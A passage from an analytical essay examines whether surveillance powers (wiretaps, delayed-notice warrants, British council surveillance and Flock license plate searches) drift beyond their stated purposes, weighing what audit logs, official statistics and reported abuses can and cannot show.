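The yearly totals need similar care. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, and explained that it had cleared a historic backlog in 2024. The office leaves out any report that fails its data checks. For 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, nearly a fifth, judges had sent in their part of the report but prosecutors had not. Wiretaps also vary greatly in how long they last and how much they intercept. One California order, which a judge extended ten times, ran for 330 days and still counts as one wiretap, and a single drug investigation in Massachusetts intercepted 315,815 messages.

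Even with these gaps, the Wiretap Report is more informative than most records of surveillance, because it covers results as well as use. By the end of 2025, that year's wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions. The report doesn't show how many of those people police would have caught by other means.

None of this is good evidence of creep. Drug dealing was on the original list of offenses for which a judge could approve a wiretap, and a drug gang is a form of organized crime. Congress has since added many offenses to the list, including terrorism and computer crimes in 2001, but it did so by passing laws. A shift toward less serious cases would be harder to spot, because "narcotics" covers both cartels and street dealers. Wiretaps cost an average of $92,963 in 2025, which makes police less likely to use them for trivial cases. Cost doesn't discourage trivial license plate searches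 in the same way, because each search takes seconds and adds almost no expense.

The annual count has not led Congress to narrow the power. Drug cases have dominated the reports for decades, and drug offenses are still on the list.

### Delayed-notice search warrants

Federal agents who search a home normally have to leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for anything they take. With a delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, they can search while the occupants are out and notify them weeks or months later. If a judge also allows them to seize property, agents often make the scene look like a burglary. Congress wrote these warrants into federal law in Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which it passed within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks.

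Officials promised that section 213 would be used against terrorism and used sparingly. The Justice Department urged Congress to pass it so that agents could investigate "without tipping off terrorists", in a phrase that EFF quotes. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) quotes James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, as saying that agents used such searches only "when it really, really matters".

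Congress added a reporting requirement in 2005 at the urging of Senator Russell Feingold, who had opposed section 213. Judges must report each application, whether they granted it, the offense, and the length of the delay, and the Administrative Office sends Congress a yearly summary. Witmer-Rich compiled the early figures. The percentages are shares of the warrants granted.

| Fiscal year | Warrants granted | Drugs | Terrorism |
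|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 300 (72%) | 6 (1.4%) |
| 2008 | 760 | 474 (62%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| 2009 | 1,145 | 844 (74%) | 6 (0.5%) |
| 2010 | 2,379 | 1,764 (74%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 3,733 | 2,693 (72%) | 11 (0.3%) |
| 2012 | 5,601 | 4,321 (77%) | 34 (0.6%) |

For 2013, EFF found that 9,401 of 11,129 requests for delayed-notice search warrants were for narcotics and 51 were for terrorism. It concluded that it was false to claim the warrants were needed against terrorism. Drugs still made up 72 percent of requests in fiscal 2023, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Fraud came second with 6 percent and weapons third with 5 percent, so terrorism can't have accounted for more than about 5 percent.

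These figures strongly undercut the defense of section 213 purely as an anti-terrorism measure, but they are much weaker evidence of mission creep, because the mix of cases hardly changed. In the first seven months of reporting, in 2006, 65 of 87 warrants were for drug cases and none were for terrorism. The practice had roots in drug enforcement. The earliest reported court decision on such a warrant dates from 1985, and a Drug Enforcement Administration agent had requested the warrant.

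The law never limited the warrants to terrorism, and people noticed at the time. The ACLU's *How USA PATRIOT Act Expands Law Enforcement Sneak and Peek Warrants* warned that section 213 would apply "in any kind of criminal case". Representative Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center site, asked in Congress what searches in all criminal investigations had to do with terrorism. The Justice Department didn't hide the law's breadth either, at least after it took effect. Its *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004) was subtitled "A Vital and Time-Honored Tool for Fighting Crime", and in testimony to Congress it named drug dealers alongside terrorists as targets (U.S. Department of Justice, 2005). It is fair to object that politicians used the fear of terrorism to pass a general power, but anyone who read the bill could have predicted the drug cases.

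Terrorism investigators can also get permission for secret searches from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and this count leaves those searches out. The tiny terrorism share therefore doesn't show that investigators had no use for secret searches. The 51 terrorism requests in 2013 may also have been important, since a rare use can matter more than all the common ones.

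The promise of restraint looks harder to defend. Federal courts granted about 13 times as many of these warrants in 2012 as in 2007, and between 2006 and 2012 they turned down only 39 of 14,216 applications. But some published comparisons exaggerate the growth by changing what they count. Mother Jones' *PATRIOT Act Warrants Used More For Drugs Than For Terrorism* (2014) lists 47 for 2001 to 2003 and 10,183 for 2012. The first figure counts warrants, while the second combines 5,606 applications for warrants with 4,577 requests to extend the delay on existing ones. This change doesn't affect the terrorism share, which was 0.9 percent in 2010 with or without the extensions.

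Witmer-Rich found a deeper problem with the growth figures. The debate in Congress over section 213 was about agents entering homes and offices or opening packages, but the text covers any warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and agents increasingly needed warrants for things they used to do without one. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that they needed a warrant to read stored email. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a GPS tracker to a car and following it for a long period was a search under the Constitution, which pushed many investigators to get warrants for tracking. Investigators nearly always delay notice of these warrants, because a tracker is useless once the driver knows about it.

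Suppose agents secretly track 1,000 phones every year. In the first year, they get warrants for 100 and use a lesser kind of court order for the rest. A few years later, judges require warrants in 900 cases. The official count of warrants rises ninefold, though agents track no more people than before and those people have gained some legal protection.

We therefore don't know whether secret searches of homes became common, which is what Congress wanted to find out. If there was mission creep under section 213, it was most likely in the kind of data agents use it to get, but we can't confirm this from the reports because they sort warrants by offense. Witmer-Rich proposed adding the type of search to the form: a physical space, a package, electronic messages, a phone's location or another tracking device. The published summary for 2023 still breaks requests down by district, length of delay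 and offense, and doesn't separate searches of homes from searches of email.

Lawmakers did use the figures in the political argument. In 2009 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would have cut the standard delay from 30 days to 7, and noted that agents very rarely used the warrants in terrorism cases. The bill that Congress eventually passed kept the 30-day delay.

### British councils

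Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, partly to make it compatible with human rights law. Local councils could use the act to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, and it set no minimum for how serious a crime had to be before officials could follow someone in public. But newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law, which made almost anything a council did with it look like mission creep.

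In 2008 Poole Borough Council, in southern England, had its staff secretly watch Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks. The council wrongly suspected the family of lying about living in the area from which a school takes its pupils. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, ruled in 2010 that the operation was unlawful, even under a broadly worded law, because it had no proper purpose and was not necessary.

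The Paton case is an example chosen by a critic, and the statistics on surveillance were poor. An official watchdog published annual totals of authorizations, but no breakdown by offense like the American tables. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, used freedom of information requests to councils and reported in 2010 that 372 of them had authorized 8,575 operations in two years, or about one a month each. Some concerned dog fouling, but councils also pursued benefit fraud, illegal dumping and dishonest traders. The total doesn't show how much of the surveillance was for minor matters or, without comparable figures for the years just after 2000, whether that share grew.

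Britain restricted its surveillance power, while the United States left its own powers largely unchanged despite having far better statistics. An innocent family under surveillance over a school place was easier to campaign about than a percentage in a court report. The British reform also didn't depend on knowing how often the power was used for each purpose. Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance. They can follow people only over offenses with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or over the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children, which rules out dog fouling because it carries only a fine.

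## What license plate search logs show

Britain's official totals showed how often councils used covert surveillance, but not why. Searches of Flock Safety's camera network leave a fuller record, because each one adds an entry to a log, usually with a stated reason. Journalists and campaigners have used these logs to show that police search the network in connection with school places, noise complaints, protests and immigration, as well as stolen cars. But the searches they found for most of these uses are a tiny share of the total.

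### From a search to a log entry

To trace a car, an officer enters its plate or a description and chooses how far back to look. The officer also chooses whether to search the department's own cameras, those of other agencies in the state or those across the country. Flock announced in December 2025 that officers must now also pick at least one offense from a menu, which follows the categories police use to report crimes to the FBI (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). They can add a reason in their own words, and must do so if they pick "Other".

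The log entry shows who ran the search, when and why, what period it covered, and how many cameras and networks it included. A network is one customer's set of cameras. The entry leaves out the result, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, so someone reading the log can't normally tell whether the officer found the car.

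Flock gives each customer two logs every month. The Organization Audit lists searches by the customer's own officers, and the Network Audit lists outsiders' searches of the customer's cameras. The Organization Audit is the better guide to what a department uses the system for, because it includes the department's searches of other agencies' cameras.

Tracing a single search can take both an agency's own Organization Audit and other agencies' Network Audits. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington state ran two searches and gave the reason as "ICE", presumably Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The office's Organization Audit shows that the searches covered 89 networks but doesn't name them. To identify some of them, UWCHR had to read other agencies' Network Audits, and it found the searches in at least ten.

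### Getting hold of the logs

Most of the publicly available logs came from public records requests. UWCHR sent requests to 48 Washington agencies and received records from more than 30. Some records officers didn't seem to know how to open the logs. Five cities refused to release their Network Audits, arguing that the audits weren't public records because nobody there had reviewed them. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had no records because it had never run either report. With these answers, the cities effectively admitted that they weren't checking who searched their cameras.

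Have I Been Flocked, the website that pools released logs, had collected 243 million searches by September 2026. The collection depends on which agencies answer requests, so it isn't a random sample of police searches.

Flock removed plates and officers' names from network logs on December 11, 2025. Have I Been Flocked's *Florence, KY Oct 2025–Jan 2026* shows the effect on the Kentucky city's log. In one week of November, the log held 253,239 searches for 66,642 different plates. In a week after the change, it held 175,531 searches but only four plates. A police officer quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* said the change was meant to protect officers and active investigations.

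That is a serious reason, but the change also means that an outsider with a newer network log can count searches but not cars. The November figures average nearly four searches per vehicle, so 400 searches might concern only about 100 cars.

According to Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, agencies can now also remove the typed reason and the case number from the logs they post online. Flock describes this as local control and says officers sometimes type sensitive details of a live investigation into the reason field.

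### One search, thousands of entries

Signal Cleveland, a local news outlet, analyzed nearly 8 million searches of Cleveland's cameras from January to mid-May 2026. As in Woodburn, outside agencies ran almost all of them. About 14 percent came from Ohio agencies, and about 1 percent from Cleveland's own police. (The outlet reports both 80,000 and about 65,000 searches by Cleveland police, and each rounds to 1 percent.) The Houston and Dallas police departments together accounted for 9 percent.

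An agency that wants to use Flock's nationwide search has to open its own cameras to every other agency that uses it. When an officer in Houston searches the whole country, the search includes Cleveland and thousands of other places, and each place's Network Audit records it. Texas detectives show up in Cleveland's audit for this reason, not because they had a special interest in the city.

Bridgewater, Virginia, has five Flock cameras, which photograph nearly 60,000 vehicles a month. According to WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases*, police searched the town's images nearly 7 million times in a year, or almost ten times for every vehicle photographed.

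Adding up several towns' logs without removing duplicates would inflate the total and distort the usage distribution, because a search that covers more networks leaves more entries. Suppose officers search mostly for cars stolen locally, but also search more networks for fugitives who could be anywhere. The combined logs would overstate the share of searches that were for fugitives.

| Purpose | Searches | Networks per search | Log entries |
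|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cars | 900 (90%) | 10 | 9,000 (1.5%) |
| Fugitives | 100 (10%) | 6,000 | 600,000 (98.5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | | 609,000 |

Nine out of ten searches are for stolen cars, but someone who pooled every log without removing duplicates would conclude that police hardly ever look for them. In general, if *p*ᵢ is the true share of searches for purpose *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the average number of networks that such a search covers, its share of the pooled entries is

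*p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*c*ₖ)

Analysts can remove the duplicates by matching the time, agency and reason of each search, but this works well only if they have logs from enough places. One town's Network Audit lists each search once but is skewed in the same way, because in this example a fugitive search is 600 times as likely as a stolen car search to include any given town. Cleveland's log is therefore a good record of who searched Cleveland's cameras but a poor guide to what American police search for, because it omits every search that officers elsewhere limited to their own cameras.

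An entry also doesn't prove that anyone saw a picture. The first data Cleveland released included 168 searches with "immigration" in the reason, although the city had been blocking such searches since November 2025. The city and Flock said the entries came from a temporary link to a separate drone network, and Flock said no images were shared. The 168 searches were missing from a later version of the data.

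### Sorting every search by offense

To learn what police mostly use the network for, we would want to know the share of searches made for each offense, with duplicates removed. No study seems to have published that breakdown.

Signal Cleveland's reporting comes closest to showing what license plate searches are mostly used for. Across all searches of Cleveland's cameras, the most common offense was drugs, closely followed by motor vehicle theft. Among the Cleveland police's own searches, motor vehicle theft came first, then weapons offenses, then "Other". The outlet gives a percentage only for "Other", which made up 9 percent of the Cleveland police's searches and about 1 percent of searches overall. The ranking suggests that much of the network's use is ordinary police work, less serious than the kidnappings that advocates cite but more serious than the loud music that critics cite. But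 the ranking doesn't show whether drugs account for 10 percent of searches or 40 percent.

Have I Been Flocked's *Dropdown Reasons* introduces a tool that groups searches into categories such as violent crime, property crime and traffic. The site must infer which menu option an officer chose from the wording of the reason, and it warns that the results may be incomplete.

Even a perfect count of menu choices would be hard to interpret. Officers can select several offenses for one search, so the shares could add up to more than 100 percent. Each department can also choose the categories on its menu. If one department removes "Other" and another doesn't, their distributions will differ even if their officers do identical work.

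The police department in Loganville, Georgia, publishes a summary showing that a count of searches can leave out much of what license plate cameras are used for. In 30 days, its 20 cameras read more than 345,000 different plates, and officers searched the data 58 times, mostly for offenses such as theft, robbery and vandalism, according to WSB-TV's *Police share how often officers search Flock camera data* (2026). The cameras also sent 11,796 automatic alerts, of which 9,077 (77 percent) were for expired Georgia registrations and 38 (0.3 percent) came from a national list of warrants.

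Loganville police search their license plate camera data mainly to investigate theft and similar crimes, but the system's alerts are mainly for expired registrations. The department's rules prohibit using the system for traffic enforcement, and the summary doesn't show whether officers acted on the registration alerts. The police chief, Dick Lowry, said that every search requires a case number and that weekly audits had found no improper use.

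Logs can also show how long a period each search covers. Van Pelt calculated in *Disproportionate by Default* that the average search in Have I Been Flocked's collection covered just over 18 days. At the Harris County Sheriff's Office in Texas, more than half of the searches labeled as welfare checks covered at least seven days. An officer checking on someone's safety needs to know where the car is now, so a week of history is hard to justify.

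Officers may retrieve such long histories partly because of a default setting. Flock's simplest plate lookup offers a choice of 1, 7 or 30 days, and van Pelt, who opposes the system, infers from a sudden change in mid-2025 that Flock had switched its default from 30 days to 7. If so, busy officers are leaving the setting unchanged, and Flock could shorten many of the histories by changing the default to one day.

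### Schools, job applicants and loud music

Most log studies count only the searches whose reason field contains certain words, such as "protest" or "ICE". This method can miss searches that officers described differently and include unrelated ones. A careless text search for "ERO", the abbreviation for the federal deportation office, would also match "heroin".

In May 2026, EFF examined millions of logged searches for low-level and noncriminal uses. Its clearest result concerns the school police in Buford, Georgia, whose district has about 6,000 pupils. Between January 2025 and March 2026, they ran more than 375 searches labeled as residency verification, or just "RV", which made up over half of their searches. The share rose to three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some of the searches covered more than 5,800 networks across the country, which seems excessive for checking whether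 a family lives in Buford.

A district spokesperson defended the practice, saying that Buford's schools are highly sought after, that the district has a continuing problem with residency fraud, and that Flock is one of the tools it uses to verify where families live.

The other agencies that EFF named used the system this way much less. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches related to pupils at five schools over three months. They said they weren't checking families routinely, only investigating forms they believed to be false, and that lying on the form may be a felony. That would make the searches part of criminal investigations, though minor ones. The police didn't say what evidence they needed before searching or how often their suspicions proved right, but they promised to document such searches better.

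The numbers are even smaller for job applicants. EFF lists five agencies that gave employment as the reason for a total of about 22 searches. Several others logged only a "background check", which could also be for something like a concealed weapons permit. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background", but their chief blamed a "poor choice of words" and said the search concerned a possible protective order violation that came up during a background check.

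EFF also found that 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints, and some of these agencies searched more than 6,500 networks. One of the agencies was in Ridgeland, Mississippi, where a former police chief had told the press that the cameras help solve cases ranging from "theft to crimes of violence". His statement and the search logs are the two records needed to argue mission creep. But the evidence is thinner than EFF suggests. EFF counts Ridgeland among the agencies that ran all three kinds of search, but acknowledges that the department's "residency" entries may have nothing to do with schools. The department didn't reply to EFF.

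### Protests and searches that name an ethnic group

For its study of protests, EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches. Tulsa police ran at least 38. The reason logged for a search was often just the word "protest", with no mention of a crime.

Some of these searches may have had a good purpose. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 over a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests, and an Arizona officer ran three over a "rock threat". Three searches in Cleveland mentioned the "No Kings" protest of March 2026, and the city said officers had seen two vehicles circling the protest suspiciously. EFF accepts that some searches may have involved real crimes, but objects that police could run them only because the cameras had recorded everyone who drove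 to the protest.

Only ten of Cleveland's nearly 8 million entries mention a protest, while EFF found hundreds in 12 million. The two studies aren't comparable, because by 2026 officers had to choose an offense from a menu and could often leave the typed reason blank. The word "protest" could therefore disappear from the logs without any change in what police were doing.

EFF also searched the logs for terms that refer to Romani people, including a common slur. It found hundreds of searches by more than 80 agencies between June 2024 and October 2025, many with no mention of a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur in six searches with a feature that identifies vehicles traveling together.

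A few cases can add many searches to such a total, as the police replies show. Fairfax County in Virginia, which accounted for more than 150 of the searches, defended its wording, saying that detectives have to use the terms other agencies have already attached to a case. The police department in Palos Heights, Illinois, said more than two dozen of its searches came from a single investigation into fraudulent contracting, and acknowledged that the wording was inappropriate. Irvine's police said their eight searches concerned a series of organized thefts.

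These entries are good evidence that officers label suspects by ethnicity and that other departments didn't object when the labels appeared in their logs, but weaker evidence that police searched for people *because* they were Romani. Establishing that motive would require checking the case files for what officers knew when they ran the search. EFF removed one agency from its list after learning that the word was a person's name.

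One of EFF's statistics does describe a distribution. In Oak Park, Illinois, 84 percent of the drivers police stopped in Flock-related incidents were Black, compared with 19 percent of residents. The gap is large enough to need an explanation, but residents aren't the ideal comparison because drivers passing through a suburb may differ from the people who live there.

Police have also begun using the cameras to look for people on foot, a change that a tally of searches by offense would not show. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of searches with descriptions such as "person on skateboard", some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

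### Immigration and a Texas abortion

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were searching the network on behalf of federal immigration agents, although ICE had no contract with Flock. The evidence came from the log of a single city, Danville, Illinois, which contained more than 4,000 searches that police had run for the federal government or with a possible immigration purpose. Every search with "immigration" listed as the reason came after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, which suggests that the network's use followed federal policy rather than any decision by the towns that had bought the cameras.

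The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism, part of the public broadcaster WHRO, did a similar study in September 2025. It checked the network logs of Bridgewater and Mecklenburg County for terms such as "ICE" and "deportee", and found nearly 3,000 matching searches over 12 months. About nine in ten came from police outside Virginia. Among Virginia agencies, the Warren County Sheriff's Office ran the most. Its spokesperson told WHRO that federal authorities had asked for the searches and that the office had stopped sharing the data on July 1, when a new state law took effect. The law also limits public disclosure of the data, which may make the study hard to repeat.

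UWCHR examined who could get into the network rather than how often they used it, and it distinguished three routes. The "front door" is direct sharing, which at least eight Washington agencies had set up with the Border Patrol. The "back door" is access without a department's explicit agreement, and the Border Patrol searched the cameras of at least ten police departments this way. The "side door" is a local officer running a search on ICE's behalf, as appears to have happened in Yakima County.

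It isn't clear how the Border Patrol got this back-door access. Flock may have given it access to every department's cameras, or the departments may have turned on nationwide sharing without realizing that it included federal agents. It is hard to tell from the logs. Police in Renton, for instance, had a list of 91 organizations that shared cameras with them, but ran searches that covered up to 6,511 networks.

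In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), acknowledged that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had run "limited pilots" with two federal agencies, partly to combat human trafficking. He said the company had reviewed the same logs its customers use. Flock later put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and nationwide searches. It has also added a filter for immigration searches, but Signal Cleveland found 12 entries with the reason "ICE STORM" that had passed through it, which the company couldn't immediately explain.

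The best-known entries in these logs are from two searches that the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas ran in May 2025 with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered 17,684 cameras and went back a week, according to EFF. Marcus, in *Texas police used nationwide license plate reader network to track woman*, reports that the nationwide search covered some 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

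The sheriff said her family feared she was bleeding to death, and he and Flock both said she was never a criminal suspect. Documents that EFF later obtained contradict this. The Record reports that the search was part of a "death investigation" that began two weeks after the abortion, and 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'* adds that police considered charging her. The public learned of the search through the log, but case records were needed to establish its purpose.

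### Abuses are selected cases too

Both sides of the debate over Flock cameras now collect examples. NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras* describes a website by Charles Fain Lehman, a scholar at the conservative Manhattan Institute, that gathers news stories about crimes solved with Flock. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists abuses, including those of a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten unauthorized searches for a co-worker. Neither collection can show what a typical search looks like, because a routine search for a stolen car would not be included in either.

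After the Washington Post reported dozens of cases of misuse, including officers who stalked partners, Flock's chief executive said that "humans make bad decisions" and that the company could make sure they were held accountable (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a fair reply to the suggestion that most officers misuse the system, but it doesn't show how many do.

The log studies improve on collections of anecdotes because analysts can often compare what they found with the total.

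| Use | Searches found | Searches in the logs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School residency, Buford police (EFF) | More than 375 | Fewer than about 750 | Over 50% |
| Immigration, Virginia logs (WHRO) | Nearly 3,000 | About 7 million | About 0.04% |
| Protests, nationwide (EFF) | Hundreds | More than 12 million | Under 0.01% |
| Protests, Cleveland log (Signal Cleveland) | 10 | Nearly 8 million | 0.0001% |

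The Virginia percentage is rough, because the 3,000 searches came from two logs and the 7 million from Bridgewater's alone. Still, only the Buford figure shows that a troubling use was the main use, while the others show only that such a use occurs. EFF writes that police "frequently" use plate readers for extremely low-level investigations, but its own counts don't support that claim outside Buford.

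The true shares could be higher, since about a fifth of the searches in EFF's protest study had reasons such as "investigation", which could cover almost anything. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but protests would be a major use only if the undercount were enormous. Even a 1 percent share of 12 million searches would be 120,000 protest searches, and EFF's keywords would have to have missed more than 99 percent of them.

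The measured share of protest-related use depends heavily on whether one counts agencies or searches. Over 50 of the 3,900 agencies in the study, or about 1.3 percent, searched in connection with a protest, but these searches made up under 0.01 percent of the total. People who live in those places may reasonably care more about their local department's habits than about the national average.

Some objections don't depend on frequency. If state law forbids police to help with immigration enforcement, one search for ICE can break it, and millions of lawful searches don't excuse that. A rare use can also do great harm. The two Texas searches are a negligible share of any log, but a woman facing a possible criminal charge over an abortion may matter more than thousands of checks on stolen cars. A critic who argues this way has to accept the same reasoning from an advocate of the cameras who cites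 the rescue of one child.

EFF calls Buford's school police by far the most prolific of the agencies it found running residency checks. In a network of thousands of agencies, the most extreme one will nearly always look alarming, and a school police force has fewer burglaries and car thefts to investigate than a city department does. The figure of more than half accurately describes how Buford's school police used the cameras, but it is little evidence of how other police departments use them.

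## How far the reasons recorded in police logs can be trusted

Most of the shares in the log studies depend on the reason an officer typed for a search, often in a few seconds. Some errors in these entries have little effect across many searches, such as when busy officers leave out the purpose at random. Others bias the shares in one direction, such as when officers with something to hide enter a respectable reason, and collecting more searches doesn't correct that bias.

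### Vague entries

More than 14 percent of 11.4 million nationwide Flock searches had only the word "investigation" in the reason field, according to an EFF count that the ACLU cites. That is about 1.6 million searches whose purpose we don't know.

*Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (VCIJ at WHRO, April 2026) covers 200,000 searches that nearly 150 Virginia agencies ran between July and October 2025, just after a state law began requiring police to report the purposes of their searches. Officers often typed abbreviations such as "CJ," "T" or "inv." More than 1,800 searches, or under 1 percent, had some version of "suspicious" as the reason. VCIJ gives no total for vague entries.

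According to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk's records over two years. Of these, "stolen" is at least a fair description of a search for a stolen car.

In Austin, more than 20 percent of searches in the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 had neither a case number nor a clear reason that the city's rules allowed. In the two quarters between, the figures were 11 and 16 percent. The Austin Chronicle obtained these numbers from a police email and notes that they weren't in the city auditor's report, which the council had received two weeks earlier. If record-keeping varies this much within a year, a small change in the share of searches recorded under a given purpose may only reflect how carefully officers filled in the form.

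When some entries are vague, an analyst can only work out a range for each reason's share of searches, as with Woodburn's undocumented outcomes. Suppose 20 percent of a department's entries mention stolen cars and 30 percent are vague. If the named reasons are accurate, the true share of searches for stolen cars is between 20 and 50 percent. An analyst who drops the vague entries gets 20/70, or about 29 percent, which is right only if stolen cars were the reason for the same proportion of the vague entries as of the rest.

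That assumption is reasonable if officers are vague because they are busy. Brad Lehmann, a criminal justice professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, told VCIJ that the poor entries may come from lapses in training or shortcuts on paperwork, and that police may still be learning a new reporting system. But an officer chasing a suspect is probably in more of a hurry than one looking for an abandoned car, so haste could also distort the mix of recorded reasons.

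One deputy in Northampton County, Virginia, ran more than 500 searches for "suspicious activity" or a "suspicious vehicle." The sheriff agreed that these entries were too general, but said the deputy often works on drug cases and may look up possible buyers who visit a suspected dealer's home. The searches covered more than 100 plates, about five searches per plate, which fits his explanation better than it fits stalking. If the sheriff is right, counting searches by their stated reason would miss about 500 drug searches. His office also ran four out of five of the Virginia searches labeled "suspicious activity," so the statewide count largely reflects one office's habit.

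Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Van Pelt describes a bulletin from a police intelligence center in Houston that advised Flock users to keep their reasons as vague as possible, such as "Investigation." An FBI office in Atlanta passed it on. The center presented this as a safety measure, because Have I Been Flocked publishes details such as officers' work schedules. The ACLU quotes a text message from an officer who had lost access to Flock after somebody using a colleague's account apparently entered "immigration" as a reason, which drew "undue attention." The message also suggests that officers shared the account, in which case even the name in the log could be wrong.

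Each news story based on honest entries gives officers a reason to write less next time. A fall in searches labeled "immigration" after the first such stories in May 2025 could therefore come from a change in wording alone.

### One car under many labels

Early on July 1, 2025, Norfolk police answered a call about a stalled Mercedes. The driver, who had an outstanding warrant, sped off and hit an officer. Police hunting for the car searched for its plate nearly 900 times, and the reasons they logged included "assault on LEO" (law enforcement officer), "stolen," "wanted," "suspicious," "NPD" and "123."

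The police had good grounds to search, but anyone sorting these entries by offense would divide one incident among assault, car theft, warrants and many unknowns. The hunt is also large enough to affect the statewide figures, since it accounts for about 0.45 percent of VCIJ's 200,000 searches, or half the number of all "suspicious" searches in Virginia.

Inconsistent labels partly cancel out in a large log if officers' mistakes don't favor particular reasons. An analyst can also count searches of the same plate over a day or two as one, but only if the log includes the plates.

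### Jokes and gibberish

A Goshen police officer searched 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk," according to EFF's study of joke entries, *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026). *Cops Search Thousands of Flock Cameras for Reasons of ‘LMAO,’ ‘IDK,’ ‘Hehe’* (Koebler, 2026) reports that other officers typed "LMAO," "Hehe," "WEIRD KID" or random letters such as "asdfg." Police in Barberton, Ohio, gave "LOL" as the reason for numerous searches between March 2024 and May 2026, according to *Cops Used ‘LMAO,’ ‘Idk’ And Keyboard Gibberish To Justify License Plate Searches* (Carscoops, 2026).

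Several departments told EFF that the searches were legitimate, and others blamed frustration with the software. *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) adds that departments disciplined few of the officers and at most "counseled" some. Koebler reports that an officer who had written "idiot" was not investigated because the department found out too late to meet the union contract's 90-day limit on investigations.

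According to Koebler, dozens of officers made such entries, so the jokes hardly affect the usage distribution of a network with millions of searches. "LMAO" is at least as informative as "inv," and "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone" is more informative than most entries because it names a crime. The jokes are better evidence about supervision than about usage. In Norfolk, one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la," and according to the Institute for Justice nobody noticed. A department that misses such an obvious joke has little chance of spotting a false entry that looks routine, such as "burglary."

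### False entries and the count of misuse

A false reason in a police log can look exactly like a true one. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labeling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* describes his case among many others.

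Company audits that rely on the reason field can also miss searches whose real purpose officers did not record. After the Texas abortion search, Flock said it had audited all searches and found no credible case of police looking for vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU objects that such an audit can find only searches that officers openly labeled that way.

The Post's August 2026 analysis of police and court records found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, a former partner, an ex's new partner or a woman the officer wanted to meet. About a week later, the paper had confirmed more than a dozen other cases. InvestigateTV separately counted more than 70 cases, all involving Flock, according to WDRB. The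 Institute for Justice's database lists 197 incidents, but these include mistaken stops of innocent drivers and a camera in Utah whose owner nobody could identify.

Flock replies that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Forty-six officers would be about one in 3,000. But this counts only officers who were caught, and the ways they were caught give little reason to think that many departments were looking for misuse.

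Most of the stalking cases surfaced only after victims reported the officers, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. One woman in Georgia learned about the searches when her former boyfriend, a police chief, texted her that he had used Flock. She later found on Have I Been Flocked that he had looked up her car hundreds of times. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* describes a Florida case in which a colleague noticed that an officer kept searching for his ex-girlfriend, whose plate he had run at least 69 times. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a deputy searched for his former fiancée's plate more than 3,000 times over several years despite periodic audits, and the case came out after a reporter asked about it. The sheriff said the system isn't well equipped to spot this kind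 of abuse, according to WBRZ's *Jefferson Parish deputy fired after allegedly using Flock cameras to track ex*.

According to many of the Institute for Justice's entries from July to September 2026, an internal audit uncovered the misuse. The wave of cases may therefore mean that departments had started looking for misuse, rather than that it had increased. The counts also depend on state law. Georgia prosecutors have charged officers specifically with misusing a license plate reader. In Idaho, the attorney general brought no charges against a sheriff who had looked up his wife's car several times a day, and said such misuse isn't a standalone crime there.

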